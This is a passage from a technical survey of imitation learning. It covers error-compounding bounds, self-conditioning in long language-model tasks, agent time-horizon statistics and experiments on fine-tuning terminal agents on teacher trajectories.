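In a simplified version of the argument, suppose a candidate policy disagrees with the expert somewhere in a share p of the expert's trajectories. The chance that it matches the expert in all n recordings is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a million candidates and 10,000 recordings, we can be 99% sure that no candidate with p above 0.18% matches every recording. The length of a trajectory doesn't affect this result, because one disagreement anywhere is enough to rule a candidate out.

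The argument holds even when the clone's own actions determine which states it sees, because the clone and the expert see the same states until they first disagree. The share of attempts containing a disagreement is therefore the same whichever of them is acting. A clone that disagrees with the expert in 0.18% of tasks loses at most R in each of those tasks.

With the logarithmic loss, the argument also applies to policies that assign probabilities to actions, because minimizing this loss step by step also makes the whole recorded trajectories as probable as possible.

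None of this contradicts the εT² result. Foster and colleagues start from the number of trajectories, while Ross and Bagnell start from the per-step error rate. Suppose a clone departs from the expert in 1% of tasks, each with 100 steps and a reward of up to 1 per step. Its average loss per task is at most 1% of 100, or 1. If it makes one wrong choice in each of those tasks, ε is 0.0001 and εT² is also 1. If it chooses wrongly at all 100 steps, ε is 0.01 and εT² is 100, although the average loss is still at most 1. The quadratic bound still holds in that case, but it is far too high because the errors are concentrated in a few tasks.

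The formula is better for judging how losses scale than for predicting their size. Counted naively, a network with a billion 16-bit weights has a log|Π| of about 11 billion, so the formula would require billions of trajectories. Its scaling with T also holds only if log|Π| does not itself grow with T. If every step needs its own rule, log|Π| grows in proportion to T, and the loss again grows quadratically for tasks with a reward at every step, which is consistent with the result from Rajaraman and colleagues.

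A learner that queries the expert also cannot improve on the formula for every policy class with shared weights. However, *A Note on Sample Complexity of Interactive Imitation Learning with Log Loss* (2024) describes a variant that does better when one counts individual labeled states instead of whole trajectories.

### Tests with horizons from 50 to 500

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by cloning trained networks in Walker2d, where a simulated two-legged figure walks, and Beamrider, an Atari shooting game. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled the rewards so that the expert's average stayed at 1. The clone started from new random weights but had the same network design as the expert, which guaranteed that it could represent the expert. The researchers also made the expert always take its most likely action.

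For a given number of trajectories, the clone's shortfall in Walker2d hardly changed as the horizon grew. In Beamrider it shrank slightly. Foster and colleagues think this is because a longer trajectory contains more examples to learn from.

Both tasks are repetitive, though. Walking takes the same skill at step 400 as at step 40. Two further tests used tasks that need a more complex policy as the horizon grows. In one, a small transformer had to close a string of open brackets in the right order. Its shortfall grew with the number of brackets, as did a rough measure of the expert network's complexity. In the other, a driving task with obstacles, performance fell slightly. A 300-step software project probably needs more kinds of decisions than a 30-step bug fix, so it seems more like the bracket task than like walking.

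Spencer and colleagues warned in 2021 that the field's usual benchmarks were too easy to expose compounding error. Plain behavior cloning did very well on them.

### Experts that vary their choices

If the expert sometimes patches the calling code and sometimes rewrites the faulty function, one disagreement no longer proves a candidate policy wrong. The learner has to estimate how often the expert does each, and frequencies take more data to pin down. Foster and colleagues show that the main part of the loss then shrinks like

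$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

instead of like 1/n. Here σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect its expected reward. If patching and rewriting work equally well, that choice adds nothing to σ².

Halving the loss now takes four times as many trajectories instead of twice as many. With the million candidates and 10,000 recordings from before, the loss can rise from roughly 0.002 to roughly 0.04. On a pass/fail task, the bound still doesn't depend on the horizon, because σ² can't exceed R², which is 1. With a reward at every step, the number of trajectories needed for a given accuracy can grow as T². Foster and colleagues proved that no method avoids this in general, even if it can query the expert. The number grows only as T if no single action can change the expected reward by more than a fixed amount.

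### Experts that the student cannot represent

A small student often can't reproduce everything a large teacher does, and a student can't copy decisions based on information it never sees, such as an engineer's memory of a conversation with a customer. Researchers call this *misspecification*. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied how misspecification affects next-token prediction, and behavior cloning more generally, in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*.

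The squared Hellinger distance between two policies measures how much the probabilities of whole trajectories differ under them. Let ε²_mis be this squared distance between the teacher and the best student in the class. Even with unlimited data, training with the logarithmic loss can produce a student whose squared distance from the teacher is on the order of T·ε²_mis, where T is the number of steps in the task. On a pass/fail task, that student's success rate can then be lower than the teacher's by as much as about √T·ε_mis. For example, if the best student's success rate would be at most 0.01 below the teacher's, the trained student's could be about 0.1 below it on a task of 100 steps.

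Part of the trouble is that the logarithmic loss has no upper limit. Suppose a student copies the teacher almost perfectly but gives zero probability to something the teacher does once in a million steps. Once that action appears in the data, the student's loss is infinite, and a student that is mediocre everywhere scores better. Developers with access to the teacher's probabilities can prevent this by mixing some of them into the student's during training, but the factor of T remains.

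Rohatgi and colleagues also proved that no method that adds up separate losses for each step can avoid a factor of order T in general. This growth comes from scoring steps one at a time, so more demonstrations don't remove it. However, their proof uses policies with separate rules for each step and a mismatch of only 2^−T between the teacher and the best student, so it doesn't show that a realistic student's error would grow this much.

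Rohatgi and colleagues describe a method that compares candidate students by how probable each makes whole recorded trajectories, and limits how much any one trajectory can count. Its loss doesn't grow with the horizon, but the search it requires is impractical. For a simplified class of language models, they proved under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can come close to this performance in general.

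### Actions on a continuous scale

All the arguments so far assume the clone often chooses *exactly* the expert's action. But a steering angle can take any value, so a clone that is off by a hundredth of a degree at every step has an error rate of 100%. It makes more sense to measure how far off the clone is and whether the gap grows.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, found that the gap between a clone's training error and its error in use can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even in systems where the effects of a small disturbance die out exponentially fast, both when nobody is steering and when the expert is. The result covers clones whose average action varies smoothly with the state and whose added randomness, if any, is the same in every state. In some of these systems, such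 a clone's error in use over T steps is at least on the order of 1.05^T times its training error, up to a cap. That factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

The proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own world stable but would destabilize the other, and the recordings don't contain enough information to tell which world the clone is in. Doing nothing would be stable in both worlds, but it would be a poor copy of either expert. A clone that copies well therefore amplifies its own small errors in one of the two worlds. The result applies to every method that learns only from recordings, including RL on recorded data.

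Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise, can avoid exponential error growth in the systems that Simchowitz and colleagues constructed. So can action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time. Plain cloning also works if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of states, which engineers can sometimes arrange by adding noise while the expert works. But if the system itself is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

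*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a steeper worst case, in which error grows as 2^T. It also shows that predicting each action from an earlier state gives the same theoretical benefit as chunking, so the benefit doesn't depend on making fewer decisions.

Worst cases may not be typical. Walker2d also has continuous actions, and cloning held up there for 500 steps. But *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) tracked errors after they entered a chunked policy and found few states in which they clearly died out. Where the researchers could determine a rate, errors often grew, though the growth leveled off over longer stretches and so didn't stay exponential. The paper concludes that developers who want a policy to correct its errors should train it to do so, because standard imitation doesn't reliably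 teach this.

### The case closest to a language-model agent

In the table, R is the largest possible total reward, which is 1 for a pass/fail task and T when each step is worth up to 1. In the last column, R, μ, the error rates and the amount of data are held fixed.

| Assumptions | Order of the worst-case loss | Effect of doubling T |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate ε on the expert's states, nothing else known | εRT | Doubles |
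| Error rate ε on the clone's own states, recoverability μ | μεT | Doubles |
| Deterministic expert, separate rules for each step, n trajectories | RT/n | Doubles |
| Deterministic expert that the clone can represent, shared weights | R·log\|Π\|/n | None |
| Expert that varies its choices, otherwise the same | R·√(log\|Π\|/n) | None |
| Expert that the clone cannot represent, unlimited data | R·√T·ε_mis | Grows by about 40% |
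| Continuous actions, smooth and simple clone | 1.05^T × training error, up to a cap | Squares the factor 1.05^T |

A language-model agent trained on a stronger model's trajectories most resembles the case of an expert that the clone cannot represent, because a smaller student is unlikely to be able to copy everything its teacher does. The exponential result for continuous actions doesn't carry over directly, since the agent chooses from a finite set of tokens and can match the teacher's choice exactly. The agent uses the same weights at every step, but its teacher usually samples its answers, which rules out the guarantee for deterministic experts.

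The match is plausible but far from certain. The √T rate describes a worst case, and none of these papers measured ε_mis for an agent working through real tasks. A student as large as its teacher and built on the same base model may be closer to the case of an expert that merely varies its choices. In theory, its copying errors would then not grow with the length of a pass/fail task, but only if longer tasks required no new skills.

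## Language models that repeat their own mistakes

A language model writes one token at a time and can't take back a token it has written. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, the computer scientist Yann LeCun (2024) concluded that such models are "doomed". If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun thought only a major redesign could fix this.

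### The exponential argument

The argument works for steps of any size. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes t steps without a mistake with probability pᵗ. Setting this to one half gives the longest task it can finish half the time:

$$p^t = \tfrac{1}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = -\frac{\ln 2}{\ln p}$$

That is about 69 steps at p = 0.99 and about 693 at p = 0.999.

The formula assumes that the error rate is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that the model never corrects itself. In slides from a later seminar, which the trade publication PPC Land reported on, LeCun adds the condition that errors are independent.

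Even if both assumptions hold, the formula supports two different conclusions. The first is that errors compound, so a model that is right 99% of the time at each step fails half of all 69-step tasks and three quarters of 138-step tasks. The second, emphasized in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), is that small gains in accuracy allow much longer tasks. Going from 99% to 99.9% makes the feasible task ten times as long, even though it looks like a minor improvement on a test of single questions.

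If a language model can recover from its mistakes, its success rate may no longer fall exponentially with task length. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) proposes testing a model with two states, on track and off track. Suppose an agent on track goes wrong with probability 1% at each step, and an agent off track gets back with probability 10%. In the long run, the agent is on track about 91% of the time, so it ends about that share of tasks on track whether they take 100 steps or 1,000. Without recovery, it would end 37% of 100-step tasks and 0.004% of 1,000-step tasks on track.

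### A task that needs no planning

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of a constant error rate on a task simple enough to rule out other causes of failure. They gave a model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the result. The model needed no knowledge beyond the dictionary and no plan beyond the words it was given.

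The experiment used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all told to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% on every turn, that chance would not have dropped below 50% until turn 69.

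Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues scored each update separately, so a model that correctly added 12 to a wrong total got credit for that turn. The decline was therefore not just one early mistake counted many times.

The model's accuracy might have dropped only because the conversation grew longer. To test this, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. When the history had no errors, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length caused some of the drop. But accuracy at turn 100 fell further as they added more errors to the history. They call this *self-conditioning*: a model that sees its own mistakes becomes more likely to make new ones.

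Larger models lasted for more turns. Given a flawless history, models with over 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Explicit reasoning made a bigger difference than size. When Qwen3 models ran in thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer was wrong.

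Reasoning also let models do more within a single turn. Without it, even the largest models tested couldn't reliably add more than about six numbers at once. Among the reasoning models of September 2025, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Those models are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

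### Later measurements

Later long-horizon tests have used other tasks. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had a model compute an MD5 checksum, a kind of digital fingerprint, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. The paper presents this as evidence against pessimism based on pᵗ, the chance of getting t steps right in a row if each is right with probability p. But under that formula, 99.65% accuracy per call gives an even chance of completing all 196 calls without error, so a long flawless run may only mean that the error rate was low.

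*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) edited models' earlier answers and again found that wrong ones caused later errors. Length separately made performance worse. Errors anywhere in the preceding answer had an effect, not only those in the last ten items.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, on a ledger of 400 records. Part of the task was to number the records, and the model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one of the numbers in the model's own output. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When Serval put a reminder of the true count before every message, all 20 runs returned to the correct numbering within two steps.

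This is a failure to recover rather than self-conditioning, because the model still added one correctly each time. The error rate did rise in another part of the ledger task, where the model had to notice when a record repeated an earlier one. Its errors there became about six times as frequent after step 200, but some of the late repeats were further from the original record, so the later steps were also harder.

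Self-conditioning may also occur in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of agents' failed attempts and judged that it could explain about 20% of failures on GAIA (a set of research questions), 33% on WebShop (a simulated store), and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores simulated in text). These estimates are rough, because an agent that repeats a failed search may be copying its own history or may simply have no better idea.

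### Why imitation could teach this

A model trained to predict text learns to continue a record in the style it started in. If the record contains mistakes, the most likely continuation may contain more of them.

Suppose a model learns from the ledgers of two equally large groups of bookkeepers who differ only in accuracy. One group gets 1% of entries wrong and the other 20%. After ten correct entries, the bookkeeper is probably from the more accurate group, and the chance that the next entry is wrong is about 3%. If one of the ten is wrong, the chance rises to 15%, and if two are wrong, to 20%. Behavior cloning trains the model to match these probabilities, which are correct for the training records.

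Suppose a language model trained on bookkeepers' ledgers keeps one itself and makes one mistake by chance. In its training data, a mistake was a sign of a careless bookkeeper, so the model continues as a careless bookkeeper would. Its error rate rises from 3% to 15%, even though the task is no harder.

Sinha and colleagues offer a similar explanation, though their experiments don't establish it. It fits their finding that making models larger doesn't solve the problem, since larger models are generally better at picking up patterns in their context. If it is right, fine-tuning only on careful demonstrators might not be enough, because the model may have already learned the pattern from the mixed text used in pretraining.

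### Policies that copy their last action

Robotics researchers found a related problem before language-model agents existed. When a cloned driving policy keeps braking because it has just braked, it shows *causal confusion*, which means it treats something that merely accompanies the expert's actions as their cause.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, tested this with Atari games such as Pong. They trained two clones with the same network design on the same demonstrations. One saw the ordinary screen, while the other also saw a small number in the corner that showed the previous action. In Pong, the second clone was better at predicting the expert's moves in recordings held back from training, but it scored lower when it played. It had learned to rely on the number, which was a good guide only as long as the expert was playing.

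Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, found that policies trained to imitate an expert on six simulated robots tended to repeat their previous actions. The policies saw two consecutive observations, from which they could work out what they had just done. Their actions were easier to predict from their previous actions than the expert's were, and the policies that repeated themselves most tended to earn the least reward.

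In both causal confusion and self-conditioning, the history contains the expert's choices during training but the policy's own choices once it acts alone. The resulting errors differ in that a copycat repeats a particular action, while a model in the running-sum task makes new arithmetic mistakes.

Hiding some of the history can help with either problem. In a driving experiment that de Haan and colleagues cite, a clone that wasn't given the car's past path had about half as many collisions as one that was. Gemma 3 12B kept its running total correct for longer when its input included only the most recent turns. But a running sum needs only the last total, while an agent fixing a bug needs a record of which files it has already changed.

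### Reasoning or reinforcement learning?

The Qwen3 models that escaped self-conditioning had been trained with RL to write out their reasoning, and either the RL or the reasoning could be the cause. RL may have shifted the models from continuing the text toward getting the answer right. Or the reasoning may have helped because the software removed old reasoning from the history, so the models approached each turn afresh. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers.

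When the researchers prompted models without RL training to reason step by step, accuracy still fell as the history got worse. This is some evidence that RL matters and that reasoning isn't enough by itself. But the comparison is imperfect because these models could still see their old reasoning, and when the researchers deleted it, the models stopped reasoning altogether.

Reasoning models are not generally immune either. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 of them difficult problems with wrong solutions and asked them to check each solution before writing their own. The table shows accuracy on selected problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition.

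| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% |
| Qwen-7B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 33.1% | 11.9% |

A Qwen3 model that reasons can ignore wrong totals from earlier turns but still be misled by a wrong solution to the current problem. Such solutions lowered the strongest models' scores only slightly, although GPT-5 lost about six points on the 2025 problems.

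Telling the models that the solution was wrong didn't restore their accuracy. Serval's reminder worked much better, perhaps because it supplied the correct number. For a coding agent, a failing test is closer to being told that the solution is wrong, since it often doesn't show how to fix the code.

Distilled models could help separate the two explanations, because they learn to reason by imitating another model's written reasoning. The two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost more than half their accuracy on the 2024 problems. But Nvidia's Nemotron models largely recovered when they had recognized that the solution was wrong, while GPT-OSS-20B did not. Cheng and colleagues suggest that training on reasoning traces may have helped Nemotron. If so, a model can learn to recover without RL, but imitating reasoning doesn't guarantee it.

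Direct attempts to teach recovery by supervised learning have had mixed results. Fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B to start afresh after rejecting a solution raised its score from 17.5% to 40.6% when it was given a wrong solution. But in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on artificial errors often repeated a mistake they had just caught. A decisive test would be to train one copy of a base model to reason by imitation and another by RL, then give both the same flawed histories. Neither Sinha's nor Cheng's experiments did this.

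### Does agents' success fall exponentially?

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to complete it. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. If agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human work, an agent should succeed 25% of the time on tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon.

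The philosopher Toby Ord once proposed this as a starting assumption, but gave it up in February 2026. According to Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a curve with one more parameter fits the data better:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

Here S is the success rate, t the length of the task and h the 50% horizon. A constant failure rate corresponds to k = 1, and a value below 1 means that the rate declines during the task. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans, which gives these success rates:

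| Length of task | Constant rate, k = 1 | AI agents, k = 0.6 | Humans, k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curve of success rate against task length can't establish that an agent's failure rate declines during a task, because tasks differ in difficulty. Such a decline would seem to contradict self-conditioning. Suppose an agent fails at a constant 0.1% per step on half of all tasks and 5% per step on the rest. It succeeds on 51% of 50-step tasks and 41% of 200-step tasks, whereas a single constant rate fitted to the first figure would predict only 7% for the second. The curve flattens because the agent still completes most of the easy tasks, although its failure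 rate never declines within any task.

Tasks seem to differ in how likely a model is to solve them. METR reports that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, and never solved another third. If it had a 50% chance of solving each task, six attempts at the same task would all succeed or all fail only about 3% of the time.

Repeated attempts can reveal more about the failure rate than the curve does. If the rate is constant within each task, succeeding four times in a row is as likely as succeeding once on a task four times as long with the same rate. The horizon for four straight successes should then be a quarter of the ordinary one. An analysis that Zhao cites found it only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. A failure rate that rises during a task would explain this, because the total risk of failure would quadruple before the task's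 length did.

Zhao's own estimates also suggest a rising rate for five frontier models in METR's older data. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The inference assumes that the mix of difficulty is the same at every length and that a short task resembles the beginning of a long one. If human time is only a loose measure of difficulty for AI, the same pattern could appear without any rise. Settling this would take experiments that give agents the same realistic task at several lengths.

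## Fine-tuning language-model agents on recorded trajectories

The trajectories an agent is trained on affect how soon it makes a mistake and whether it detects the mistake. Developers choose the tasks, the teacher and the parts of each trajectory that the agent learns to copy, and recent experiments have compared such choices one at a time.

*FireAct* and *AgentTuning*, both from 2023, are early examples of the method. For *FireAct*, GPT-4 answered questions from several datasets, and a smaller model then trained on its successful trajectories. *AgentTuning* stored each trajectory as a conversation, with the environment as the user and the agent as the chatbot. Its goal was a model that could handle unfamiliar kinds of agent task without getting worse at ordinary language tasks.

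### From a task to a change in the weights

Developers first need tasks that a program can set up and check. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) built such tasks from questions on the programming forum StackOverflow. A language model turned each question into an instruction, the files the task needs, a reference solution and a set of tests. The researchers then ran the reference solution in a container, an isolated software environment, and kept the task only if the tests passed.

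Next, a teacher attempts each task through a *harness*, a program that runs the model's commands on a computer and returns the results. Yang and colleagues used Terminus-2, which gives the model a single terminal. At every turn the model writes an analysis, a plan and some commands, then receives the text on the screen after the commands run.

Most pipelines then discard the trajectories that a verifier rejects.

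The trajectories kept for training must also be in the format the student model will use, because a harness that reads commands from one field will ignore a correct command written anywhere else. *FireAct* converted its trajectories to the ReAct format, in which the model alternates between written reasoning and actions.

Training then minimizes the behavior-cloning loss, leaving out the tokens that came from the task or the environment. If the agent wrote 3,000 of a record's 10,000 tokens, the loss has 3,000 terms, but the student predicts each of those tokens from all the tokens before it, including the ones left out of the loss.

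In the largest run in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), the student made five passes through 100,000 trajectories in batches of 96, which comes to about 5,200 weight updates.

### Trajectories that don't fit in the context window

The number of tokens a model can read at once is limited by its *context window*. Raoof and colleagues cut off every record at 32,768 tokens. This may remove nothing from the record of a short bug fix, but it can remove most of the work from the record of a task that takes hours, including the final steps.

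Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *KLong*, trained a 106-billion-parameter model to reproduce research papers, which means reading a paper, writing the code and running the experiments. A full attempt can take 12 hours. The researchers split thousands of trajectories from a teacher model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, into overlapping pieces. Each piece of a trajectory starts with the same prefix, which contains the task instructions and the steps in which the agent reads the paper, and continues with a stretch of later steps.

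Suppose an attempt takes 700 steps, and the window has room for the prefix and 200 steps. With an overlap of 50, the pieces cover steps 1–200, 151–350, 301–500, 451–650 and 601–700. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i}\sum_{t \in \text{piece } i} \log \pi_\theta\big(a_t \mid p,\ \text{piece } i \text{ before step } t\big)$$

where p is the prefix. Steps in an overlap count twice. The student predicts step 310 once with the 159 preceding steps in view and once with only nine.

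Splitting a trajectory can remove information that the teacher used. The teacher may have chosen its action at step 400 because of an error message at step 120, but the student's context contains only the paper and steps 301 to 399, so the student has to copy the decision without the reason for it. This is a mild form of the problem that arises when the student cannot represent the expert. Keeping the paper at the start of each segment preserves the information most likely to matter throughout.

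After general fine-tuning on code, mathematics and search, the model averaged 115 turns per paper and scored 38.6 out of 100 on PaperBench, which grades reproductions against detailed rubrics. After further training on the split trajectories, it averaged 733 turns and scored 55.9. The teacher scored 69.8. Step-by-step imitation can therefore keep an agent working usefully for hundreds of turns, although PaperBench gives partial credit, so a score of 56 doesn't mean that the agent finished 56% of the papers.

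It is unclear how much of the gain came from splitting the trajectories. Liu and colleagues compared the new model with one that had not trained on any paper reproductions, rather than with one trained on the same trajectories cut off at the end of the context window.

### Choosing the tasks

Raoof and colleagues ran more than 100 controlled experiments for the OpenThoughts-Agent project. In a typical experiment, they changed a single decision, generated 10,000 trajectories, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on them and tested it on three benchmarks. The teacher model was usually GLM-4.7.

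The source of the tasks made the biggest difference. Among 95 sources, the best was SWE-smith, a collection of artificially created bugs in real software. Students trained on it resolved 32% of a 100-issue sample from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 0% for the worst source. But a good source for one skill could be mediocre for another. Students trained on questions from SuperUser, a forum for computer users, resolved only 13% of the software issues but had the best result on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The final recipe therefore mixes the top four sources.

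The 2023 procedure from *AgentTuning* has held up better than its data. The paper's task collections ranked in four of the bottom five places, even when a much newer teacher demonstrated the tasks.

Selecting tasks to which GPT-5 gave long answers raised the average score to 17.4%, compared with 14.1% for a random selection. Rewriting the instructions to make tasks harder didn't reliably help.

Of three filters for the finished trajectories, the best dropped those with fewer than five turns. Longer trajectories also contain more text to learn from, so Raoof and colleagues repeated the comparison with 145 million tokens on each side. The longer trajectories still gave better results, 18.0% versus 14.5%. The final recipe uses this filter and doesn't check whether the teacher solved the task, so the student presumably copied some failed attempts.

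Adding more data kept raising scores only if the tasks varied. When the researchers collected more attempts at the same tasks, scores leveled off between 31,600 and 100,000 trajectories. One of the four sources, a forum about the cryptocurrency Tezos, had only 997 distinct tasks. A language model reworded these into more than 21,000 versions without adding any new underlying problems. With these versions, scores kept rising up to 100,000 trajectories. This fits the theory of counting demonstrations, which assumes that every trajectory is an independent sample, because repeated attempts at a task add less information than attempts at new ones.

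Fine-tuning on the full set of 100,000 trajectories raised Qwen3-32B's score on SWE-bench Verified from 29.1% to 54.0%, and its average over seven benchmarks from 22.8% to 44.8%.

### Why the strongest agent can be a poor teacher

A stronger agent can give worse demonstrations. Of the five teachers that Raoof and colleagues compared, GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest on the benchmarks, but its students were the weakest, averaging 11.9% against 18.2% for students of GLM-4.7.

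Yang and colleagues tested this with tighter controls. They used only tasks that all four teachers had solved, about 8,100 in total, so neither task difficulty nor the teachers' success could explain a difference between students. They also kept the harness and training recipe the same. All scores in the table are for Terminal-Bench 2.0.

| Teacher | Its own score | Turns per trajectory | Changes made after looking | 8B student | 32B student |
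|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 3.8 | 2.5% | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 5.4 | 7.3% | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.7 | 6.5% | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 7.3 | 13.4% | 10.5% | 20.6% |

The weakest agent produced the best students at both sizes. Small gaps in the last column mean little, since Raoof and colleagues report a standard error of about 1.6 points for their 32-billion-parameter student on the same benchmark. But the five-point gap between DeepSeek's and Claude's students is harder to explain by chance.

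Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to how openly a teacher inspects files and checks its work. DeepSeek tends to list a folder before writing to it, read a file before editing it and look at the result afterwards. Claude more often goes straight to the edit. A strong model can skip these steps because it is good at guessing what a file contains, and when the guess is right, the trajectory passes the tests. A student that copies the trajectory also learns to edit without looking, but it guesses less accurately.

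The fourth column of the table measures this habit with what the paper calls the *targeted observation ratio*:

$$\text{TOR} = \frac{\text{changes preceded by a look at the relevant file or folder}}{\text{all changes}}$$

If an agent edits four files and had opened only one of them beforehand, the ratio is 25%. Opening an unrelated file doesn't count.

A ranking of four teachers could be a coincidence, so Yang and colleagues also changed the training by removing from the loss every turn in DeepSeek's trajectories in which the agent only looked at something. The student could still read those turns and their results, but it was not trained to produce them. The score of the 32-billion-parameter student fell from 20.6% to 13.8%, and that of the smaller one from 10.5% to 3.8%. Reading about inspections evidently doesn't replace being trained to carry them out, which the agent must do itself when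 it works alone.

Part of that drop may have come from having less to learn from, since the mask removed about 40% of the turns. A second test controlled for this by masking the same number of turns in different ways:

- Masking looks at files or folders that the agent later changed lowered the score to between 17% and 18%.
- Masking other looks lowered it only to 19.7%.
- Masking looks at random gave 19.1%.

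These differences are small for a benchmark of 89 tasks, but they run in the direction that the explanation predicts.

In the most persuasive test, the researchers kept Claude as the teacher and had it redo the 8,100 tasks, with instructions to inspect the relevant files thoroughly before changing anything. Claude's ratio rose from 2.5% to 6.6%, and its 32-billion-parameter student improved from about 15% to 19.5%. Claude also solved 95.4% of the full set of practice tasks, up from 88.7%. So a developer may be able to use a strong teacher instead of a weaker one, provided its recorded steps include this kind of inspection.

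Failed attempts were also useful for training. Yang and colleagues trained students on 2,500 trajectories in which DeepSeek had not solved the task. The larger student scored 16.1%, about the same as the student trained on 8,100 successful Claude trajectories and far above the untrained model's 3.4%. The smaller student scored 3.5%, barely better than without training. A capable enough student can apparently learn how to work on a task from failed trajectories. Yang and colleagues rule out one alternative explanation, that DeepSeek's trajectories are better training data because they contain more errors and repairs.

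### How much of a long trajectory to copy

Even if visible checking is what makes a trajectory useful, training on every step of the longest trajectories isn't best, as Dang, Just and Jia (2026) found in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same 59,000 DeepSeek trajectories four times, cutting the trajectories off at a different length each time. They then gave each of the four trained models eight attempts at each task in an earlier version of Terminal-Bench.

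| Cutoff (tokens) | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 78 | 24 | 10 |
| 8,192 | 97 | 25 | 22 |
| 12,288 | 111 | 29 | 35 |
| 16,384 | 110 | 26 | 51 |

Students trained only on the openings of trajectories tended to stop too early. Those trained with the longest cutoff continued longer than necessary, averaging 12.7 turns on successful attempts instead of 10.8. They also solved fewer different tasks, but solved them more consistently.

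Dang and colleagues explain the plateau with a bound. Let H be the number of steps that the student trains on and T the length of the full trajectory. With probability at least 1 − δ, the student's excess imitation loss over the full trajectory is at most

$$B(H) + \sqrt{2}\,\Gamma M\sqrt{\frac{C(H) + \log(2/\delta)}{N}}$$

B(H) is the harm done when the student never sees the later steps, and shrinks as H grows. C(H) measures the complexity of what the student has to learn, and grows with H because by step 40 every attempt has its own history. N is the number of trajectories, M is the largest possible loss, and Γ limits how badly errors on the early steps carry over to the rest. With N fixed, the best cutoff can lie in the middle. The bound applies to how well the student predicts the teacher, not to how many tasks it completes, and it doesn't explain why students persist for too long.

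They propose being selective about the later steps. They first trained a model on all trajectories up to 8,192 tokens. They then scored the continuation of each long trajectory by its probability under that model, and resumed training on the most probable ones. With a cutoff of 16,384 tokens, keeping the top half gave 122 successful attempts instead of 110 and reduced total training time by 23%. Keeping the top three quarters gave 126.

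The scoring may account for less of the benefit than the selection as a whole. Keeping the *least* probable half at the same cutoff gave 120 successes, almost as many as keeping the most probable half. The choice of half mattered more at 12,288 tokens, with 121 successes against 112. Some of the benefit probably came from training in two stages.

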